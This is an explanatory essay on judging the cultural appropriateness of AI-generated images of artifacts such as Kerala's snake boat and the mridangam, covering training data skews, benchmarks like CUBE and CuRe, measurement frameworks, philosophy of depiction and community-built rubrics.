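# Cultural appropriateness in AI image generation: what it means to depict a culture's objects correctly

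## What is being judged: generated pictures of cultural objects

An image generator is an AI model that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. People use these models for advertising, illustration and design, and some of the pictures show objects that matter to a particular people, such as a garment, a drum or a festival boat. Cultural appropriateness is a proposed standard for judging such pictures, but there is no agreement yet on what the standard should be.

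The Chundan Vallam, or snake boat, is a long, narrow boat with a raised prow that crews race at water festivals in Kerala, a state in southwestern India. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "a photo of a Chundan Vallam" to Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3. It produced pictures of South Asian food, buildings and people. When they then gave it an English paragraph describing a slender wooden boat with a rising, pointed bow on Kerala's backwaters, it drew boats.

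The paragraph came from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI generator that rewrites short prompts into long ones before it draws. The paragraph itself was flawed because it specified intricate carvings on the boat, whereas the Kerala residents in the study wanted the bow to be plain wood. A carved bow is harder to recognize as a mistake than a plate of food in place of a boat, because only someone who knows the boat will object to it. Most of the disagreement about cultural appropriateness concerns less visible faults like this one.

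### How a generator learns, and why rare objects go wrong

Image generators are trained on pictures with captions. LAION, a family of public collections used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, pairs images from the web with their alt text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to pictures. A text encoder, itself a trained model, turns each caption into numbers. The developers add random noise to the picture, give the generator the noisy version and the caption's numbers, and adjust the generator's settings so that removing the noise produces a result slightly closer to the original. After a very large number of repetitions, the settings link words with shapes, colors and materials. Given a new prompt, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt's numbers. Some generators use another method but also learn from captioned pictures.

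At no point does the generator look an object up, so a great deal depends on how many captioned pictures of it were in the collection. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them image generators. Performance followed the logarithm of the count. If n is the number of examples, then roughly

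performance = a + b · log(n),

where a and b are constants. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. A large share of the concepts were rare, and they tended to be rare in all the collections at once. The generators in that study belong to the first generations of Stable Diffusion and its contemporaries, and the scores measured general attractiveness and match to the prompt, not whether a drum had the right straps. The finding explains why rare things suffer. It gives no figure for how badly a given cultural object will come out today.

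Rarity also varies by region. Among captions that mention a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% across the three collections in *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), compared with 3.8% for Africa and 1.8% for South America. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a similar skew toward industrialized and English-speaking countries, although China has the most mentions. In the three collections, countries with more pictures had only moderately more varied ones.

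The name may also contribute to the errors. "Chundan Vallam" is a Malayalam phrase spelled by sound in Roman letters instead of its own script. An encoder trained on few examples of the phrase breaks it into fragments, which probably convey little beyond a loose association with the region. That would explain the South Asian houses and food. Writing the prompt in the original script can produce even worse results. In *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages*, Mittal, Sudan and colleagues (2024) prompted four generators with captions of ordinary photographs, translated into 30 languages. A captioning model then described each picture in English, and the researchers scored how closely that description matched the original caption, in percent. Three of the generators scored as follows.

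| Generator | English | Malayalam | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 64.5 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Midjourney | 64.3 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| DALL·E 3 | 65.7 | 57.7 | 54.0 |

These prompts described everyday scenes, so the drop comes from the language rather than unusual subjects. For some scripts, Midjourney produced images of Indian gods regardless of what the caption described. DALL·E 3 did far better in most languages, but its performance also fell sharply in those with the least material. For Manipuri, it scored 35.2 in Bengali script and 11.2 in Meitei script, though the two sets of prompts came from different translation sources, so script may not be the only cause of the difference.

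Most generators still do not advertise support for languages other than English, according to *SoS* (2026). The usual remedy is to translate the prompt into English. This works for everyday scenes but less well for words with no English equivalent. *NeoBabel* (2025) argues that translation flattens or distorts the concepts these words express.

Lack of data may not be the only cause of these errors. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) examined two generators that gave culturally neutral or English-looking pictures in response to prompts in other languages. They concluded that the models had the cultural knowledge but the prompts failed to activate it. Amplifying the relevant internal units, without retraining the main model, improved the results. The snake boat partly fits this explanation. Stable Diffusion 3 could draw a long wooden boat, but the name alone did not trigger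 this, and even with detailed prompts the details stayed wrong. Johnson and colleagues collected ten pictures of the boat from each of five generators, and none of the fifty had all the features that Kerala residents had listed as essential. GPT-Image-1, a 2025 OpenAI model and the newest of the five, produced nine acceptable guide canes out of ten, eight acceptable boards for the Tamil game Pallanguzhi, and no acceptable boats.

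Newer systems seem to err differently, by drawing a typical object instead of the specific one. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models describe 374 museum objects, fed the descriptions to OpenAI's image service as it stood in late 2026, and asked another model to name the culture in each resulting picture. That model named the recorded culture for 55% to 59% of the objects, compared with 52% when it was shown photographs of the objects themselves. Yet it identified the specific object in only 0.49% of the pictures. It managed only 2.67% with the photographs, so it is weak at identifying objects, and the written descriptions had already lost some detail. Even so, the generated pictures looked more typical of their culture and less like the specific object than the photographs did. The model named the recorded culture in 86.4% of the pictures of East Asian objects but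 only 32.8% of the pictures of objects from the Americas, which it often mistook for European work.

### Objects, practices and people

Material culture is the physical things a group makes and uses, together with their meaning for that group. Here, an artifact is a made object with significance for a particular community. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of harmful outputs from image generators, uses connotation, which is what a word or picture suggests beyond its literal content, to decide what is culturally specific. It counts "vedic school" as culturally specific, but not "school", because a link to one culture is part of what "vedic school" means.

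Johnson and colleagues use "community" to mean people who share a cultural identity, so a community need not be a nation or an ethnic group. One of their three communities is blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, whose artifacts were the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing in raised dots. Residents of Kerala considered the snake boat and the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border. The objects for Tamil Nadu, the neighboring state, were the Pallanguzhi board and the Mridangam, a two-headed drum of South Indian classical music.

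The main subject here is artifacts, as distinct from people and from practices such as the festival of Pongal or the dance form Bharatanatyam. An object on its own is easier to judge. A picture of a person, for example, raises questions about skin color, age, dress and poverty that a picture of a drum does not.

However, objects can't be cleanly separated from practices and people. A drum lying on its side is positioned for playing, and a racing boat usually has a crew. Kerala residents cared which way the rowers faced and what they wore, so judging a picture of a boat with rowers partly means judging how it shows the practice and the people who carry it on.

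### Appropriateness is not appropriation

Cultural appropriateness is a quality of the picture. It is different from cultural appropriation, which is the taking or use of a group's cultural goods by outsiders. People who use the term "cultural appropriation" usually mean that the taking was wrong.

Cultural appropriation and inaccurate depiction can occur separately. A fashion company could print a picture of a Native American warbonnet on a T-shirt, and critics could call it appropriation while agreeing that every feather was right. If a woman from Kerala asks for a snake boat to put on a family invitation and receives a Chinese dragon boat, the picture is wrong even though she has appropriated nothing.

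Johnson and colleagues start with a deliberately loose definition of cultural appropriateness, as how far an AI image of an artifact fits and respects the community's values, norms and systems of knowledge. They leave each community to fill in the rest. The definition still takes a side, because it judges images by the community's standards. Someone who thinks a good photograph is enough to judge an image against would not accept it. The definition also includes both knowledge and values, which can conflict when a picture is accurate but the community would rather not see it.

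### From a vague idea to a score

Two people who disagree about whether a picture of a snake boat is appropriate may have different standards in mind, or they may share a standard and one of them has misread the picture. Social scientists have long had this problem with words like "democracy" and "ideology". In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a four-level framework for addressing it, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted to generative AI in *Position*.

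The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term, such as an appropriate picture of a Chundan Vallam. The next level is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that specifies what to observe and how to combine the observations into a result. Johnson and colleagues used a rubric of yes/no criteria (the boat is long and narrow, the bow is plain), and a picture passes only if it meets every one. The third level is the instrument, the procedure that applies the definition. It might be a person with instructions or a model judge, which is an AI model that scores the picture against the rubric. The bottom level is the measurements. For the fifty boats, a human annotator passed none and a model judge passed 17%. Both used the same definition, so the gap comes from the instruments.

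People can systematize the same background concept in competing ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) use hate speech as an example in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the argument. Hate speech can be defined as speech that promotes violence or as speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A calmly worded pamphlet for taking the vote away from a minority fits the second definition but perhaps not the first. According to both papers, AI researchers tend to skip systematization and go straight from the vague idea to the test. For StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping in language models, paid workers received a broad definition and each had to decide, for instance, whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

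The braille notetaker shows why it helps to keep the levels separate. Some real notetakers have a QWERTY keyboard, and others have a braille keyboard with a few large keys. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard, partly because it emphasizes touch and supports their case for public spending on accessible technology. The final rubric nevertheless accepted both keyboards as appropriate. A rubric that accepted only the braille keyboard would also have been reasonable, and inspecting the pictures more closely wouldn't settle which rubric is right, because the disagreement is about what to measure.

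Another criterion in the same rubric required valid braille, with dots in cells of two columns and three or four rows. Nobody in the study disputed that definition, but the model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found valid braille in 66% of the pictures, while the human annotator found it in 10%. The two agreed on only 39% of the pictures. Because this disagreement is about how to measure, a better judge could resolve it, but further discussion among blind people about what they want would not.

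The ladder applies to more than the concept. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that a measurement also needs a defined amount, a defined set of instances and a population that they come from. The population matters in the snake boat test, where Stable Diffusion did so badly with the bare name that it was given long English descriptions, and it scored zero even with that help. A person who types only "Chundan Vallam" is drawing from a different and worse population of pictures.

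### Five views of the standard

Most of the argument over cultural appropriateness is about what to measure, and there are five main positions.

- A correct picture is one that matches the real object, as reference photographs and reliable records show it.
- Members of the community set the standard, and they may prefer one accurate picture to another.
- No single correct picture exists, because objects vary and members of the same community disagree about them.
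- Some designs and objects belong to a people, and depicting them requires that people's permission, however good the picture is.
- Anyone may depict any culture's objects, and no community holds a veto over the result.

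## The view that a correct picture is one that matches the real object

This view rests on the fact that artifacts are physical things with features anyone can check. A mridangam drum has two heads, a braille cell has two columns of dots, and a jebena, the Ethiopian coffee pot, is a clay vessel with a narrow neck. A picture that gets these features wrong is wrong no matter who looks at it. Fidelity is how closely a picture matches the real object, or reference photographs of it.

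Fidelity still works as a standard when nobody is left to consult. In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked DALL·E 3 for an amphora of Hermonax, a vase painter of ancient Greece, and the results lacked details specific to such vases. An archaeologist with a few photographs can point out the errors. When the community still exists, its members matter as witnesses. A Kerala rower's opinion of a snake boat counts because he has sat in one, but a good set of photographs would override his memory of the stern if the two disagreed.

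Errors also misinform people. Someone who has never seen a jebena can't tell that a picture of one is wrong and will probably believe it. Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, argues that realistic synthetic media reduce people's ability to show one another things, even if they add to what people can tell one another. A photograph of a jebena shows what one looks like. A generated picture is more like a stranger's description, which is worth little unless the stranger is reliable. For a generated picture, being reliable would mean matching the real object.

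Judging every picture by whether it matches the real object also treats cultures alike. A picture of the Eiffel Tower with three legs is incorrect, and nobody proposes asking Parisians for their opinion before judging it. If the same rule covers Ghanaian food and Ethiopian pottery, researchers can compare image generators, find out where they fail and repeat the test on new ones.

### Particular objects and kinds of object

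"The real object" is ambiguous. A picture of the Eiffel Tower has to match one particular tower, but there are many jebenas, and a person who asks for "a jebena" usually has no particular one in mind. Philosophers call a picture of a kind of thing, rather than of a particular one, a genre picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) discusses genre pictures as a difficulty for the theory that pictures work by resembling things, since there seems to be no single thing for one to resemble.

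A picture of a particular building can be wrong because of one misplaced window. A picture of a kind of object needs the features that every object of that kind has, but its other features can vary as much as they do in real examples. A picture of a jebena coffee pot with an unusual handle is correct if potters make such handles. A single photograph is therefore a poor reference for a kind of object, because a correct picture may differ from it in color, size and decoration, and a picture that copies its color and background may still get the spout wrong.

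A typical picture is also not necessarily a correct one. Aperture's *What Is Realism in the Age of AI* describes image generators as averaging billions of pictures into a statistical representation of a concept. Their output is therefore likely to be a typical example of that concept. A typical temple is fine if the user wanted any temple, but it is a mistake if the user named a particular one.

Resemblance can't determine which thing a picture is of. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that a painting resembles a copy of itself more closely than it resembles its subject, yet it does not represent the copy. John Hyman defends a role for resemblance but limits that role to how a picture presents its subject. In his example, one portrait of Tolstoy shows a dark-haired man sitting and another shows a gray-haired man standing. Both are of Tolstoy, and on Hyman's account this is normally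 because the painter intended it.

### What a generated picture is a picture of

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim held that people can see many things in a marked surface, but only some of them are correct. He called whatever decides between them the standard of correctness, and he gave the maker's intention a central place in it. If an artist draws a snake boat and a viewer takes it for a Chinese dragon boat, the viewer is mistaken, because the artist meant a snake boat. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting*, the painter's intention counts only so far as the painting lets viewers see what he intended and work out that he intended it, so a painter can't make a blot a picture of a boat just by saying it is one.

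This standard concerns what a viewer should see in a picture. The boat's accuracy is a further question, which arises only once it is clear that the picture shows a snake boat.

A photograph's subject is determined by what caused the image. If a photographer believes she is photographing one twin but the other is in front of the camera, the photograph is of the other twin. The blog post *Can AI let me see Karl Marx* (2022) describes how a photograph of Marx is made when light bounces off him, strikes a plate and changes its chemistry. Philosophers disagree about how to fit photographs and paintings into one theory. According to Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, Wollheim and Robert Hopkins use the maker's intention as the standard, while Dominic Lopes uses the source of the information in the picture. Newall gives photographs and other pictures different standards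 and derives both from a single rule.

A generated picture fits neither model well. The person who typed the prompt had an intention, but may not know what a snake boat looks like and did not shape the prow. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* compares generated images to photographs because their likeness to the things named in a prompt does not depend on the user's beliefs. But unlike a photograph, a generated picture is not formed by light from one particular boat. Training blended photographs of many boats into the generator's settings, so the causal chain leads back at best to a kind of boat. *Depiction and synthetic images*, forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*, presents AI images as counterexamples to the intentional standard. It considers three responses: a theory of depiction that leaves out the maker's intention, a different theory that keeps it, or the conclusion that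 synthetic images depict nothing.

A defender of fidelity can probably avoid choosing among these, because the prompt can settle the subject of an image, just as an order settles the subject of a mural. If a restaurant owner who has never seen a jebena orders a mural of one, the mural should show a jebena, and whether the painter got it right depends on what real jebenas look like.

Terrone argues in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction* that the standard of correctness determines which kinds, individuals, features and standpoints matter for understanding a picture. A prompt for an AI image names the kind of object, and sometimes the individual, but the features have to come from the real object.

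On this account, Stable Diffusion 3 failed to depict a boat at all, rather than depicting one inaccurately, when it drew plates of food for "Chundan Vallam", because nobody can see a boat in those pictures. The account has difficulty with names that have several meanings, such as "damper", which is both an Australian bread and a device that suppresses vibration. Rege and colleagues left such names out of their test.

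### CUBE and the problem of comparing countries

In most tests of fidelity, researchers list named objects, generate pictures of them and ask people from the relevant country to rate the results. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, an early large test of this kind. It covers food, landmarks and art (including clothing) from Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States. Its scores are now out of date because they are for two older models, Google's Imagen 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL.

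The researchers began with Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. A program followed links from general entries such as "dish" to narrower ones and kept those with a country attached. "Bread" has no country, for example, but it leads to filone, an Italian loaf. GPT-4 Turbo then removed entries that did not belong, and GPT-4 added popular ones that were missing. The final list had about 300,000 names. For the ratings, the researchers picked 1,000 well-known objects. They used local Google results as a rough guide to popularity and checked the choices by hand.

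Raters in each country saw a picture and a description of the object. They said whether the object shown belonged to their country, then scored from 1 to 5 how well the picture matched the description (faithfulness) and how realistic it looked (realism). The two scores can differ widely. One picture of sushi got 5 for faithfulness but 1 for realism because the fish looked "hard and made of glossy plastic".

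Kannen and colleagues report lower scores for countries of the Global South, especially in faithfulness. Imagen 2's pictures of landmarks averaged 4.0 for France and 2.4 for Nigeria, but only 2.2 for Japan, which is not in the Global South. The scores for its pictures of food are even more unexpected.

| Country | Faithfulness | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| France | 3.1 | 3.4 |
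| India | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Raters in the two countries probably used the scale differently, a risk that Kannen and colleagues acknowledge, since the generator is unlikely to have drawn Brazilian food twice as realistically as American food. Comparisons between two generators are fairly reliable when the same people rate both. Comparisons between cultures are much less reliable, which makes a shared test somewhat less promising.

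### Measuring variety with the Vendi score

A set of pictures can mislead even when each one is accurate, such as when a user asks for tourist landmarks and gets eight European ones. CUBE therefore also measures variety, using the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different items in a collection.

For N pictures, write the similarity of each pair into an N-by-N matrix, with 1 for identical and 0 for nothing in common. Divide the matrix by N. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N then add up to 1, and they reflect how the pictures fall into groups. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

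VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where 0 log 0 is taken as 0. For four pictures it works out as follows.

| The four pictures | Eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two matching pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | log 2 | 2 |
| All different | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | log 4 | 4 |

Partly similar pictures score in between. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.5, for example, have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

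The researcher decides what counts as similar. Kannen and colleagues matched each picture to the nearest object on their list, then compared the pictures by object, country or continent. In batches of eight food pictures, Imagen 2 produced the equivalent of about 7.3 different dishes, from 4.7 countries and 2.6 continents.

They also divided the score by N and multiplied it by the pictures' average quality, as estimated by a model trained on human preferences. A perfect result would be 1. Nearly all of Imagen 2's dishes were different, but its score for different dishes fell to 0.24 because the average quality was only 0.27. Most of the shortfall in this case comes from the quality estimate, although the researchers take the low totals as a sign that generators lack cultural diversity.

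The Vendi score is meant to measure variety, not accuracy, so four different pictures of a boat would score 4 even if all of them were wrong. Rege and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02 to 0.05) between Vendi scores and people's ratings of how well pictures matched real objects and fitted their country. Because people were not rating variety, this result doesn't show how well the score measures it.

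### Rating pictures against photographs

In CULTDIFF, raters compare generated pictures with reference photographs. Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, listed 50 buildings or landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods for each of ten countries: Azerbaijan, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They collected five photographs of each item through Bing, because photographs of the same thing vary with angle, light and weather. Three image generators then produced pictures of the items, and three raters per country saw one generated picture at a time beside three photographs. They scored the picture's likeness to the photographs, its match to the description and its realism.

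The researchers conclude that generators do better for countries with a large presence online, but the difference between well-represented and underrepresented countries was not statistically significant. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked high and Ethiopia often ranked low, but some results point the other way. South Korea, which they class as well represented, had the lowest score for how well food images from the generator FLUX.1-dev matched their descriptions, at 1.55 out of 5. China came last for likeness in all three categories with Stable Diffusion XL, and Azerbaijan came first for architecture with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With only three raters per country, one harsh rater can lower a country's average substantially.

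CuRe, the benchmark from Rege and colleagues, covers more countries but fewer objects, with 300 artifacts from 64 countries. The artifacts fall into six equal groups: food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. For each country, three raters who identified with its culture judged how likely the thing pictured was to be found there, how much it resembled four photographs and how likely it was to be the named object.

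Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored highest of the three generators rated, with 2.4 out of 5 for likeness to the photographs. The much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 2.1. The newer model's rating in a public contest, where people choose the better of two pictures, implies that it would beat the older one about 93% of the time. The contest uses different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that pictures became far more attractive without becoming much more faithful.

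An image generator can draw the right broad kind of object but the wrong specific one, as one did with banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. Given only the name, the generator drew a bank. Given the name and "Ghana", it drew a man. When the prompt also said that banku is a dumpling, it drew a dumpling, but a Ghanaian viewer found it generic. A person who did not know banku would have no reason to doubt that last picture.

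Software can compare pictures with photographs more cheaply than people can, but not yet well enough to replace them. In CuRe, automatic similarity to the reference photographs correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with raters' judgments of likeness, but only at 0.17 to 0.27 with their judgments of whether the thing shown belonged in their country. The model that Bayramli and colleagues trained to predict their raters' likeness scores reached a correlation of 0.18 with those scores.

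### Correcting a picture by editing it

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested whether asking a model to change a wrong picture helps. They used five families of open models and six countries (China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States). Their prompts covered 36 subjects, from houses to snacks to weddings, in traditional, modern and unspecified versions. When a prompt named no country, the pictures most resembled those for the United States.

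In the editing test, each model edited a picture five times in a row, each time with an instruction to make it represent a given subject in a given country. Experts from that country rated the original and the results of the first, third and fifth edits. Their ratings fell sharply, while CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text, stayed flat or rose slightly. A developer who relied on CLIPScore would have concluded that the edits were harmless.

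The experts' score averages cultural representation with general image quality, so part of the fall may be ordinary damage from repeated editing. Other results also point to a cultural problem. When Seo and colleagues asked for a picture in the style of another country, the models often changed the palette or added stock symbols but left clothing, buildings and signs largely unchanged. American scenes stayed photographic, while the models tended to turn scenes for other countries into drawings or paintings. In another test, the models added local details one at a time to a plain green mannequin, and writing in the local script often came out as gibberish.

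### Current generators and the drift toward the typical

Newer models have replaced most of the generators in these tests, and recent evidence on fidelity is more limited. General tests have begun to include culture. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) lists "Cultural Elements" under real-world fidelity, along with the accuracy of a historical period's clothing and technology. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that a picture can satisfy the literal prompt and still lack culturally meaningful details, which general-purpose measures often miss.

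Polytropos, the study of redrawn museum objects, provides evidence on a current generator. Jiang and colleagues distinguish information about the particular object, such as its inscriptions, layout and wear, from information about its type. They conclude that the descriptions keep information about the type but lose information about the particular object.

Their examples support the second half of that conclusion. Each description sounded like a description of East Asian art but got something wrong. A model described a figure in a Chinese wall painting as facing forward, though viewers saw it from behind. In other descriptions, yellow in a Japanese print became gold, and stone panels with natural patterns became ink paintings on stone.

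The claim that objects drift toward what is typical of their culture has weaker support. It rests mainly on the generated pictures being recognized more often than the photographs, but this gain was clearly above zero for only two of the five models that wrote the descriptions. The largest gain, about 7 percentage points, came with descriptions by GPT-4.1-mini, which also did the recognizing and may more easily recognize pictures made from its own descriptions. For European objects, the generated pictures were recognized slightly less often than the photographs.

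A comparison with museum curators offers some further support. Jiang and colleagues also gave the generator the museum's own descriptions of 230 of the objects. For 11.7% of these objects, the culture was recognizable in the photograph but not in the image generated from the curators' text, and for 10.9% the reverse was true. With the models' descriptions, these losses were 9.1% to 11.7% and the gains were 10.9% to 15.2%. The models' descriptions therefore lost about as much as the curators' but usually added more that was typical of the culture. Some of the loss seems to come from putting an object into words at all, whoever does it.

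Whether drift is an error depends on the request. A museum that wants a picture of one particular vase can't use a picture of a typical one. A user who wants any vase of that kind can, although repeated pictures of typical vases will hide how much real ones vary. Additions to the prompt can cause the same drift. When DALL·E 3 expanded a request for a mridangam in the study by Johnson and colleagues, it placed the drum on an ornate gold and red cloth, which is a possible setting for the drum but not part of it.

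### The choices behind the reference photographs

A critic can accept these findings and still object that the reference photograph is not neutral, because somebody chose which boat to photograph, from where and on what day. Goodman and the art historian Ernst Gombrich argued that there is "no innocent eye", because what people see and how they depict it depend on their experience and interests. Marchetti (2026), in *Triangulating Depiction*, likewise describes pictures as cultural products that rest on intentions, conventions and norms, and this description applies to reference photographs too.

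The critic can find much to object to in the benchmarks. Rege and colleagues cite an estimate that tourists took about 47% of the pictures from underrepresented countries in one large photo collection. Bing's ranking helped determine which photographs CULTDIFF used. Kannen and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata reflects global inequalities in who records knowledge, and an object with no entry there was unlikely to be included in their list. All of these benchmarks use countries as stand-ins for cultures, so they give little coverage to minorities and to peoples who live across borders.

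Museum catalogues have the same problem. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the catalogues label 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas "American", but the recognizing model gave that answer for only 25% of the photographs. Some of its European answers may describe an object's style reasonably and count as errors only because of how a museum filed the object.

The best reply is that choosing a viewpoint does not create the facts seen from it. On Hyman's account of shape, a round coin seen at an angle has an elliptical outline, which changes as the viewer moves but is a matter of optics, not opinion. Similarly, a tourist and a drummer would photograph a mridangam differently, but both photographs would show a drum with two heads. The objection also relies on the standard it is raised against, because anyone who says that tourists' photographs misrepresent a place is comparing them with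 something more accurate. The remedy is better references, such as photographs by the people who make and use the objects.

This reply works for the features of a given object. It is less convincing about which objects belong to a kind and which of their features matter, because that depends partly on how people use the objects and what they call them. Some critics go further and deny that culture has any ground truth. A defender of fidelity can reject a three-legged Eiffel Tower or a bank in place of banku without settling that dispute. But fidelity gives no reason to prefer one accurate picture over another, as with the two keyboards of the braille notetaker.

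## The view that community members set the standard

Blind participants preferred the notetaker's braille keyboard to its other keyboard, although both are accurate. If community members set the standard, this preference matters in judging whether a depiction is correct.

The view rests on the claims that people who use an object know which of its features matter, and that people whose culture it belongs to should have a say in how others see it. But the people who know an object well aren't always the people with a stake in how it is shown. A Norwegian percussionist who has played the mridangam for thirty years may know it better than most residents of Tamil Nadu, but few people would let her decide how a tourism campaign for the state should show it. A blind teenager who has never touched a notetaker has a stake in how pictures show blind people's equipment, even if he doesn't know where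 the keys go.

### What users know

A photograph of a mridangam may show the grain of the wood, the leather straps and a black disc on a drumhead, but not which of these features a drum must have to be a mridangam. The disc looks like decoration to someone who has never heard the drum.

The disc gives the drum its notes. Kumar (2023) explains the physics in *Musical Excellence of Mridangam*, a review of the treatise of the same name by Umayalpuram K. Sivaraman, a celebrated player, and two scientists. A string fixed at both ends vibrates at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency, in the ratios 1 : 2 : 3 : 4, so we hear a clear note. An even, round drumhead vibrates in the ratios 1 : 1.59 : 2.14 : 2.30, so we hear a beat with little pitch. The disc, which contains iron oxide, adds weight at the center of the head and brings the overtones close to whole-number ratios. Indian drum makers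 discovered this by listening, and the physicist C. V. Raman described it in a 1935 paper, after experiments he began in 1919.

Johnson and colleagues generated forty pictures of the drum with DALL·E 3, Flux.1 Dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and the disc was missing from all of them. A player would notice that the pictured drums couldn't produce the right sound, while someone who took the disc for an ornament would call this a small fault.

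A defender of fidelity can still treat community members as sources of evidence, since an outsider can learn about a drumhead's acoustics from players or from laboratory measurements. In practice, members know much more than outsiders, especially about objects that few people have written about, but a careful outsider could learn as much.

### A say in how others see the object

Community members have a claim to a say because the pictures affect them, whether or not they know more than other people. Johnson and colleagues point out that pictures affect how other people see a community and how its members see themselves. If school slides and advertisements keep showing guide canes as walking sticks, the consequences fall on blind people and usually not on the person who typed the prompt. Blind participants in the study found such pictures disappointing as well as misleading, because the pictures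 didn't show that blind people have a material culture of their own.

The most defensible form of the view lets members choose among accurate pictures and decide which features a picture can't leave out. Their stake in how their culture is depicted is a good reason to give them these decisions, but a poor reason to let them declare an inaccurate picture accurate.

Some developers already use a definition with both parts. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic AI models, defines cultural alignment in its image generator to include covering culturally specific things and depicting them faithfully. The definition also includes following locally expected preferences when a prompt leaves details open, such as what people wear. Applying it requires knowing what local people expect, which Johnson and colleagues tried to find out by asking them.

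### How the rubrics came about

The study's 27 participants were 10 blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Researchers from these groups helped choose two objects for each community. The workshops took place online, in English, between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants in the UK received £75 and those in India 500 rupees.

To get pictures for discussion, the researchers generated a pool for each object with Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3, sorted it by appearance and picked a varied sample. They added real photographs for the cane and the notetaker because some features, such as a correct keyboard, were easier to find in a photograph than to generate.

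In the UK, nine blind or low-vision people each brought a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative. One partner was also visually impaired, bringing the number of visually impaired people to ten. The facilitator read out a description of each picture, following a template by a blind member of the team, so that every cane's shape, material and color were described. The participants imagined a media company that supplies pictures for slides and said whether it could show each picture or should never show it, and why. They could ask their partners about anything the description left unclear.

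The Indian participants met in groups of four or five for two hours, with one group for each object and a facilitator from their own state. They imagined a tourism advertisement instead. Each person rated sixteen generated pictures as fit to show, in need of improvement or unfit to show. The group then discussed the ratings. The groups also ranked four sets of pictures from best to worst and looked online for varieties of the object that the generators had missed.

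At the end of every workshop, participants listed the features a picture must have. The facilitators asked which of these could vary and which mattered most.

The researchers then sorted the comments into visible features and reasons. For example, a guide cane's straight handle is a feature, and the reason it matters is that a hooked handle makes the cane look like a walking stick. They turned the features into yes/no criteria and the reasons into themes that group the criteria. They dropped features that participants disputed or considered less essential. This left 48 criteria: 5 for the Kasavu saree, 7 for the guide cane, 8 for the Pallanguzhi board, 9 each for the mridangam and the notetaker, and 10 for the snake boat.

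Four people wrote the list for the boat and five wrote the one for the drum, which are small groups to set a public standard. Johnson and colleagues treat them as experts on their own experience and do not present them as representatives of a state.

### Functionality and recognizability

All three communities judged the pictures by two standards. One was functionality, or whether the object in the picture could do its job. Blind participants imagined holding the cane or reading the braille with their fingers. Participants from Tamil Nadu looked for the leather straps along the mridangam, which players adjust to tune the drum. Participants from Kerala cared about the boat's narrow shape because it affects how the boat races.

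An object is recognizable if the picture keeps the features that distinguish it from similar objects of other groups. A Kasavu saree without its white cloth and gold border is, as one participant put it, "just a saree". Some pictures of the Pallanguzhi board looked like checkerboards, and some pictures of guide canes looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use.

Usability and recognizability are separate standards, and a picture can meet one without the other. A cane with candy-cane stripes would work, but a viewer might not recognize it. Nobody could read a notetaker with five rows of dots in each braille cell, even though it would be easy to recognize.

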